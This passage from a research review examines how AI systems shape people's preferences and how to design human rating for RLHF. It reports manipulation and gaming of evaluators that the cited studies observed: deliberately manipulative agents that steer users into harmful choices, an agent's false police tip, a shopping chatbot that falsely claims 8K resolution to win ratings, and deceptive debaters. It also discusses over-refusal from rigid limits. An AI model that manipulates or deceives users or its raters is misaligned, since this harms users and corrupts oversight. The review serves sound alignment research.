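The first manipulative agent more than tripled the rate of harmful shifts, but people found it about as helpful as the neutral one. The list of tactics made little difference to people's choices. In the financial situations, about 60% of cases with either manipulative agent ended in a harmful shift, compared with 28.3% or 35.8% for the neutral agent (the paper gives both figures). Ratings were a slightly better warning there, since 97.5% of people found the neutral agent helpful, compared with 86.8% and 78.9% for the manipulative ones. Still, a developer who saw only the 78.9% figure would have had little reason to investigate.

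Participants couldn't lose money or a friend in these situations, and people might resist more when the consequences are real. The researchers also measured choices immediately after the conversation, so the results don't show lasting changes in what people value. Some participants may have kept the same goals but believed something false about a product.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI influenced people without necessarily harming them. The researchers asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies' shares, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. Any order was defensible. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, and presented it as its own judgement. For half the participants, it tied its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, age, income and where they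 lived. The other half received the same company data, recommendation and sequence of arguments without this tailoring.

With this tailoring, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it, and their new rankings were closer to the AI's. The tailoring made no detectable difference to seven ratings of the AI, including its quality, correctness, likeability and trustworthiness. For six of the seven, the researchers could rule out differences larger than 0.4 standard deviations, but not smaller ones. Adapting the AI's style to each person's personality had no reliable effect on decisions or ratings.

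People felt more influenced when the AI tailored its arguments (5.20 versus 4.46 on a seven-point scale), but evidently still changed their rankings. However, tailoring had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest in each company, so the change in rankings may overstate how much their intentions changed. People who disagreed most with the AI at the start judged its advice less correct but were more likely to change their ranking.

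Ratings were therefore an unreliable measure of influence in all three sets of experiments. People rated harmful flattery higher than criticism, gave manipulative agents fairly high marks, and rated tailored advice about the same as untailored advice, even though the tailored advice changed more of their decisions. The researchers had designed or instructed these AIs to flatter, manipulate or persuade, so the experiments don't show that training alone would produce this behaviour.

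### Which preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why training could reward influence even if nobody asks for it. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in steps. At each step an agent acts, the situation changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too, and write the score as

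R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation, a is the AI's action, s′ is the situation that follows, and θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action can change θ as well as s, so the person may score the same action differently before and after it changes her.

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first dislikes conspiracy theories and scores seeing them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them at +100. If the AI then does nothing, he goes back to disliking them. We assume that doing nothing always scores 0. The total over five rounds depends on which version of Bob does the scoring.

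| Whose preferences score the AI | Always show conspiracies | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −500 | 0 |
| Bob as he is in each round | −100 + (4 × 100) = 300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 500 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows counts both the old and the new preferences, and gives a tie at 0. But the tie depends on the invented scores being equal in size, and there is no obvious unit for comparing how strongly the two Bobs feel.

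Carroll and colleagues examine eight ways of scoring an AI and find a problem with each. The table shows what the AI would do under each scoring method if Bob starts in his original state.

| Score the AI by | What it does with Bob | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| His preferences at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock in preferences he would have outgrown |
| His preferences at each moment | Influences him if there are at least three rounds | Rewards making him easier to please |
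| His preferences at the end | Influences him, even in a single round | Rewards any influence that wins his approval |
| The preferences he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him develop in better ways |
| His preferences at each moment, allowing only actions that don't alter their natural course | Leaves him alone | May rule out almost everything |
| His present preferences, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Can still reward quick tricks, and limits planning |
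| One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| Every set he could come to have, acting only if all of them find the result at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Scoring the AI by Bob's starting preferences is unsafe if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist. The AI would keep showing him conspiracies and would draw him back if he lost interest. This rule can even lead the AI to push people away from their starting preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would urge him to become a poet and then to remain one, however miserable he was. Scoring the AI by the preferences he would have had without it can fail in the same way.

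An AI that plans only one step ahead has no incentive for slow persuasion, but it is still rewarded for clickbait, which gets a click now and disappoints the reader later. Planning further ahead would take that disappointment into account, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations. But it can also make changing someone's preferences worthwhile. If the change loses 1,000 points at first and then gains 1 point a day, the gains outweigh the loss after 1,000 days. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for cases where a person can move from one set of preferences to another but not back. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than any available without it, an AI that is scored by the person's preferences at each moment and plans far enough ahead will do best by causing the change. Measuring long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI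 proposed, could therefore discourage clickbait but encourage slow persuasion.

The researchers liken standard RLHF to scoring by preferences at the end, since raters judge an answer after reading it. Anything in the answer that sways the rater, such as flattery or an air of authority, can raise its score. The researchers also note that RLHF resembles the rule that looks one step ahead, because it usually treats each answer separately. Cheng's participants were in a similar position to the raters, because they judged the AI after it had told them they were right. The same conversation could both please them and change the standard by which they judged it.

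The mathematics doesn't determine which preferences should count. Suppose the AI urges Bob to exercise instead. He hates this at first, but comes to enjoy it and is glad of the encouragement. The numbers could be the same as before, but many people would now favor Bob's later preferences. The examples are deliberately simple and assume that the designer knows every reward function and how each one changes. They show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. In practice, a developer would also have to estimate the preferences, and even with better estimates would still have to choose which preferences to count.

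### Limiting influence

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, so designers should govern how they do it. Under their proposal, Constructive Alignment, an AI would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

- Inner coherence means that the AI should not set a person's short-term wants against her goals, commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement means that she should still approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
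- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the AI changes her preferences.
- Epistemic integrity means that the AI should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty means that the less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Kanwal and Tran measure influence by comparing the preferences expected with the AI to those expected under some baseline, such as no AI or a human tutor. They limit both the gap at any step and the sum of all the gaps. For example, suppose a reader's liking for long articles would stay at 60 out of 100 without a recommendation system. With the system, it falls to 58, 55 and then 51 over three weeks. The gaps are 2, 5 and 9, which add up to 16. If the limits were 8 for any one gap and 20 for the sum, the system would break the first limit in the third week.

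Because the gaps are summed, a single helpful lesson that permanently raised the reader's score by 2 points would add 2 to the sum every week and push it past 20 in the eleventh week, even if the system did nothing more. The developer could avoid this by measuring against a good human tutor who would have taught the same lesson, but someone would have to decide that the lesson was desirable.

The five limits would prevent different kinds of influence. Epistemic integrity would rule out the false information that Sabour's agents sometimes invented, but not necessarily the tailored arguments about shares, which drew on the same company data as the untailored ones. Reflective endorsement is weak against successful manipulation because it relies on the person's judgment after she has been manipulated. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, would gladly endorse what had happened to him. Much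 therefore depends on bounded influence and the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a starting point and leave open the baseline, the sizes of the limits and the measure of distance.

### Why not forbid influence?

All advice influences people, including good advice. Sabour's neutral agent led people to switch to the best option in 28.2% of emotional cases and 31.7% of financial ones. A rule against changing anyone's choices would have prevented those improvements along with the harmful shifts. Even without personalisation, 26.7% of the people in Rahman's experiment changed their ranking after talking to the AI. Families, schools and friends also shape what people want, and few people think this should stop.

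Freezing preferences could also do harm. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned his preferences while he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot always tries to satisfy those preferences, it will probably encourage the patterns, even if he would have come to question them later. Kanwal and Tran accept that when preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, leaving them as they would be without the AI is the wrong standard.

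These objections count against a ban on influence, but they don't make all influence acceptable. Sabour and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which gives reasons openly, from manipulation, which pursues a hidden aim by exploiting biases or emotions. This distinction fits their own agents, but the shares experiment is harder to classify. Participants noticed the AI was tailoring its arguments and felt its influence, but they didn't know the researchers had fixed its recommendation in advance.

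Consent can help. Someone who signs up for piano lessons is asking for her abilities, and probably her tastes, to change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could include people's preferences about how their own preferences should change. But people can revise those too. In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. She then changes her mind and tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger.

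She may have decided, on reflection, that she had been too strict. Or the assistant may have learned that soothing her worries about her health made her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. She could make the same request, and give the assistant the same rating for granting it, in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would need to know how she came to change her mind and what the assistant had told her.

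## How should oversight be designed if preferences vary?

Developers can rarely find out how each rater's preferences formed, but they can control how they ask about them. They decide what to ask, how to present it, whom to ask, when and how often, and what help to give. Any of these choices can change people's answers, so leaving the rating task unchanged doesn't make it neutral.

### What to ask

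It usually makes sense to ask about facts and specific harms before asking how good an answer is overall. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work could first say whether the agent contacted any outside organisation, wrote anything untrue or did anything that can't be undone. A second person can check those answers regardless of what either reviewer thinks of the work. These questions would have exposed the false police tip, provided the rater could see the form.

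The developer might then want to calculate the overall judgement from the facts instead of asking people for it. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this. The researchers invented four codes of conduct, covering clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code banned three features, such as a high sugar content. One group of people said which features were present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a person reported any of the three. Another group read the code and judged directly whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and twenty people in each group judged every item.

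The calculated verdicts were harsher than direct judgement, with 15 to 20 percentage points more violations for meals and dogs and up to 8 points more for clothing and comments. Telling the first group what kind of setting the items were for didn't remove the difference. Under all four codes, models trained on the factual answers also flagged more violations than human judges.

People may want stronger evidence before they say that someone has broken a rule. Whatever the reason, a developer who calculates harm from a checklist could end up with a model that refuses too much. A safer approach is to ask people for the facts and then ask directly whether the answer breaks the standard. The experiment didn't test that order, because the people who judged violations gave their verdict before identifying the features. Asking both questions also takes longer.

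Written standards help too. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same raters check three similar sets of comparisons, each in a different way, then trained a reward model on each set. When raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, the model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points, from 71.0. When they also had notes on what a good answer to that request should do, it rose by 1.1 points. When they followed a full protocol, which let them use search engines and AI tools, it rose by 3.2 points.

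The main objection to written standards is that raters may agree because they are all following the same author. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol gives raters less freedom and may miss minority preferences. These limitations matter little when raters judge whether code runs, but more when they judge whether a joke is offensive.

### How to show it

An RLHF algorithm has to assume something about how people compare two options. Developers usually look for an algorithm that fits people's behaviour. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead changed the task to make people's behaviour fit the algorithm.

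Participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. One path could have more points so far than another but show worse decisions, for instance because the vehicle collected a coin but moved away from the goal. The researchers tried to get people to judge paths either by the points so far or by the quality of the decisions.

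| Change to the task | People per group | Moved towards judging points so far | Moved towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number beside each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then use another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear change |

In the last test, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other participants saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A follow-up test added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. In that test, a question meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up made them judge its decisions instead. Developers need to test new wording on people because its effect can be hard to predict.

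This training may mould raters to suit the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing what people valued. That is plausible in their game, because they had taught everyone the scoring and knew what a good path was. Nobody has such a scoring table for chatbot answers. Training raters to be more predictable could lead them to ignore considerations that the algorithm can't represent, and the better fit would look like progress. As a check, the developer could ask people who haven't had the training to judge the finished models.

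Some simpler changes to the display carry less risk. The easiest is to swap the order of the answers. Suppose a rater has no preference but picks the answer on the left 80% of the time. If she sees the pair again in the same order, she will choose the same answer (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 68% of the time, which looks like a fairly stable preference. If the developer swaps the answers, she will choose the same one only 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Random ordering stops the bias from favouring either answer across the whole dataset, but her individual ratings still give no information about the answers.

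A developer can check whether wording affects ratings by asking the same raters the same question in two wordings. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, which they note was not a controlled experiment, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores after minimal changes to the wording. Someone also has to decide whether the two wordings are equivalent, which was difficult with the two reactor requests.

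A developer must also choose between showing answers singly and in pairs. Pairs make features easier to compare, as with Hsee's dictionaries, but a rater's choice of the better answer doesn't show whether both are unacceptable. One solution is to ask whether each answer is acceptable and then which is better. This takes three judgements instead of one, so it may be worth doing only where harm is likely.

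Finally, raters need a way to say that they have no preference. Some will use it to avoid thinking, but without it the developer can't tell indifference from a weak preference. These no-preference ratings are worth keeping. Liu, Zeng and colleagues discarded pairs when a rater couldn't decide which answer was better, which gives a reward model a clearer signal but removes evidence of where people have no clear view.

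### How often to ask

Asking the same person again can reduce random error. In the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters preferred the same answer on both occasions 68% of the time. Suppose each rater has a usual choice, gives it with probability p, and makes independent errors. Two of her answers agree if both match her usual choice or both depart from it, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

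This gives p = 0.8, since 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If she rates the pair three times and the developer takes the majority, the result matches her usual choice when at least two of the three answers do:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Three ratings therefore raise the match from 80% to about 90%, and five would raise it to about 94%. The developer needs the third rating only when the first two disagree, which happens 32% of the time, so the average is 2.32 ratings per pair.

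The calculation assumes that p is the same for every pair. But raters would also agree with themselves 68% of the time if they had a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and answered at random on the other 64%, because 0.36 + (0.64 × 0.5) = 0.68. On those 64%, a majority of three would be as random as a single answer. Three ratings per pair can't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict that all three will agree 52% of the time. With four ratings, the predicted rates of full agreement are 41% and 44%, so a developer would need many pairs to tell the explanations apart. A "no preference" option is an easier way to find the pairs on which people have no view.

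Repetition also doesn't remove a bias that affects every rating. Suppose the shorter of two answers is correct, but the longer one looks more thorough, so people pick it 80% of the time. Taking the majority of three ratings would raise the error rate from 80% to about 90%. Asking three different people wouldn't help if length impressed them all equally. The developer would have to change the task, for example by asking raters to check a specific claim in each answer.

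Repeating every rating would be expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating a small subset can be enough to show how reliable the data are. Repeating 500 of 10,000 ratings would raise the cost by 5%, and the estimate of retest agreement would usually be within about 4 percentage points of the true figure. Ghafouri and colleagues do not specify how much checking a developer needs.

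Asking raters the same question twice can also show which of them are careful. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares checking raters against an expert's answers with checking them against their own earlier answers. In its calculations, the second method works better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when people are almost evenly split and a careful rater may often disagree with an expert. The paper also considers linking pay to consistency. A rater could earn the bonus, however, by remembering her earlier answers or always choosing the longer response.

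### How much weight to give each answer

Raters are often more consistent when they feel strongly, so the memory study dropped slight preferences when building its model, which left 291 of 821 judgements. Weighting judgements by strength of preference would have kept more of the data.

The retest rates were 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones. By the same calculation as before, this implies that raters make their usual choice about 85% and 71% of the time. If errors are independent, the best weight for a rating is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the rater makes their usual choice. The weight is about 1.7 for a strong preference and 0.9 for a slight one, so a strong preference should count about twice as much. However, these estimates come from only ten people.

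AISI lists as an open question whether weighting ratings by confidence would improve alignment. Such weighting could give too much influence to people who always sound certain. For factual questions, a developer can reduce this problem by checking how often each rater is right when she says she is sure. Questions of value have no such check, so the weighting would favor people with firm opinions, even though someone who sees both sides of a dispute about free speech isn't necessarily a worse judge of it.

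### Whom to ask, and whether they should talk first

Who should judge an AI's output depends on the question. Someone who can run and test code should judge whether it is safe, and more votes from people who can't are a poor substitute. For judging whether advice about a disability is respectful, people with that disability have relevant experience that a general sample may lack. The developer should record raters' relevant backgrounds, or else a difference between groups will look like random disagreement. Choosing raters this way slows recruitment, and recording their backgrounds requires them to share personal information.

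Discussion can improve factual judgements. In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment in which 5,180 people estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then by agreeing on answers in groups of five. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. Bahador Bahrami and colleagues found in 2010 that pairs who discussed what they had seen did better on a visual task than either person alone if both were about equally good at it. If one was much worse, the pair did worse than its better member.

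Seeing other people's answers can make people's own answers more alike without making them more accurate. Jan Lorenz and colleagues found this in 2011, when they let people see each other's estimates but not discuss them. A developer can limit this effect by asking each rater for a private answer before and after a group discussion, and keeping both. If the answers change, notes from the discussion may show whether someone pointed out a fact or the others deferred to the most confident person.

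Discussion among raters can be useful because it shows why they disagree. If they discover that they read "helpful" in different ways, the developer can split the question in two. For questions of value, however, agreement after discussion isn't evidence that the group has found the right answer. Group discussion also takes far more time than individual rating, so it is better suited to writing standards and reviewing a sample of hard cases than to routine rating.

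### When to ask

If an answer's value depends on what happens next, a later rating can be much more informative. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots that advised shoppers. They trained one chatbot on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome. In both cases, a language model played the shopper.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the finished chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products. They first rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product.

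| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same ratings at first, but their later ratings differed by more than a point. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Such a claim raises a shopper's expectations, so it earns a good rating at first. But it can't change a simulated outcome that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so Liang and colleagues argue that collecting ratings in hindsight removes the incentive to mislead.

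The shoppers had clear, fixed requirements. Hindsight is less reliable if the AI may have changed what the person wants, or if raters blame a sensible decision for a bad outcome. Collecting ratings before and after the outcome helps, since a large drop is a sign that the answer created false expectations. But real outcomes can take months, and the researchers note that a simple simulation may not be enough for complex decisions with long-term effects.

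Raters may also need more time to think before they answer. AISI asks whether extra reflection is worth getting fewer ratings. It suggests that people should decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard, and spend most of their time on the choices in between.

### What help to give

Breaking a judgement into parts can help. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used an AI to read choices people had already made, ten at a time, and propose criteria that might explain them, such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. In one run, the AI reduced its proposals to 12 criteria, which the researchers then weighted to predict people's overall choices. The resulting model predicted 72.8% of new people's strong preferences, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge that simply picked an answer.

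Learning the weights from overall choices avoids the rigid rule that made Balagopalan's calculated verdicts too harsh, but it also preserves whatever influenced those choices. For example, one feature compared how many headings each answer had. A developer who doesn't want to reward headings would have to notice that feature and remove it.

AI systems can also help people while they rate. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared several ways of labelling pairs that already had careful human labels. In the most successful method, people guided an AI that also saw similar pairs people had labelled before. The table shows how often each method matched the careful human labels.

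| Method | Objective items | Subjective items |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone, without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| AI guided by people, with similar examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison somewhat favours the combined methods, because the people who made the reference labels could also use search engines and AI tools, and the similar examples came from the same collection of labels. The gain on objective items is still easy to believe, since a search engine or a test run can settle many factual questions. On subjective items, a closer match may only mean that the method better reproduces one group's judgement. The labels cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and the work took fewer than 20 people about nine months.

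In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) show what can go wrong with subjective items. They asked 410 people to label the themes in quotations from community conversations, many about COVID-19 vaccines. Some saw AI-suggested labels. Five people labelled each quotation, and the researchers kept every label that at least three chose.

The overlap between these majority labels and GPT-4's was 40% without suggestions and between 81% and 87% when people saw GPT-4's suggestions. People were no faster with the suggestions, but they felt more confident. One label, for people who based their vaccine decision on data, went from 4 uses to 19. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

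The suggestions also made the AI look better than it was. Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with the human ones using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when labels are wrong or missing. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Full agreement among the five raters rose from 8% to as much as 38%, so a developer who treated agreement as a sign of quality would also have been misled.

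People don't always defer to an AI. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) asked raters to review errors already marked in translations. They changed more of an AI's marks than another person's, and changed their own least. But even people who reviewed their own work found errors they had missed, so a second look can help without any AI. If a developer uses an AI, raters should record their own judgement before they see its suggestion, and the developer should keep both. The labels used to test an AI should come from people who haven't seen its suggestions.

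In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Each system is meant to expose the other's mistakes, a check that a single adviser doesn't provide. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites earlier work in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often even when the advisers were wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

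Some of these comparisons are unfair to the single adviser. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that researchers often made the adviser defend an answer it would not have chosen. It also notes that debate has helped most when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, and less in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this difference was well within chance (p = 1.0), so it isn't evidence that the benefit carries over. Weaker AI judges didn't improve. In the COVID-19 study, by contrast, AI judges that took on the profiles of particular people reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for human judges. A developer who wants to save money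 by replacing human judges with an AI judge would need to test that AI judge on the task it would do.

Debaters can also exploit the judge's weaknesses. AISI describes earlier experiments in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or complicated arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Debate is best suited to questions with a correct answer. It may bring out more considerations on a question of taste, but a skilled debater could create the preference that the developer meant to measure.

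### What to do when answers stay unstable

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, fix confusing tasks, and train on genuine preferences. These recommendations don't cover what a model should do when no reliable rating is left.

| What the checks show | What the developer should do |
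|---|---|
| Answers change with the order or wording, or raters interpret the question differently | Revise the question and test it again |
| Each rater is consistent, but raters disagree | Record the disagreement and who holds each view |
| Raters remain torn after a clear question and time to think | Record that they are torn, and don't force a winner |
| Raters can't give a reliable answer and a mistake could cause serious or irreversible harm | Stop using preference as the test and apply a fixed safety limit |

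The last row takes priority over the others. If people disagree about whether an AI should call a politician a good role model, the developer can record both views and train the model to explain them. If they disagree about how long an answer should be, users can choose the length. But the score for helping someone override a nuclear reactor's safety controls shouldn't depend on how the request is worded. Under a fixed limit, the model should refuse such help even if a panel of raters found one version of the request harmless.

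The severity of the possible harm justifies a limit on what an AI may do. If unstable answers from raters were enough, developers would need rules even for trivial matters such as greetings. Limits are also useful when the AI may have influenced the raters or when raters can't see what it did. For example, a developer could forbid an agent to submit forms to outside organisations without permission, however highly people rate its reports.

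Fixed limits can block harmless requests, such as a student's question about how reactors shut down, and they can become outdated. Applying them also still takes judgement. Balagopalan's participants often disagreed about whether a feature was present, even though each code listed only three features. A developer should therefore ask several groups of people to apply a draft limit to borderline cases, and rewrite it if they apply it differently.

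### Who sets the limit

When a model could seriously harm people who never agreed to use it, legislators and regulators should set the minimum standard, because they are accountable to those people in a way that raters and companies aren't. Laws can't cover every case, so the developer will write many of the detailed limits. It should publish them with its reasons and let outside experts and people likely to be affected challenge them. Raters then judge whether an answer breaks the limits, and their votes no longer determine what the limits are.

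One objection is that this moves the problem to whoever writes the limit, since legislators, company staff and experts are subject to framing and anchoring like anyone else. They may also have interests that raters don't, such as a company's wish to release a product. Ghafouri and colleagues write that alignment becomes a political question about whose judgements count as human values.

A written limit still depends on human judgement, but it makes that judgement easier to examine. Its writers can spend months on a decision that a rater makes in seconds, and critics can read the wording and propose a better one, which they can't do with a threshold that emerged from thousands of separate ratings. The writers can also test themselves for framing effects, as they would test raters. Two groups could draft a limit from the same cases, with one reading descriptions of the harm prevented and the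 other reading descriptions of the help refused. If the drafts differed greatly, the framing probably influenced them, and the writers would have reason to reconsider before the limit took effect.
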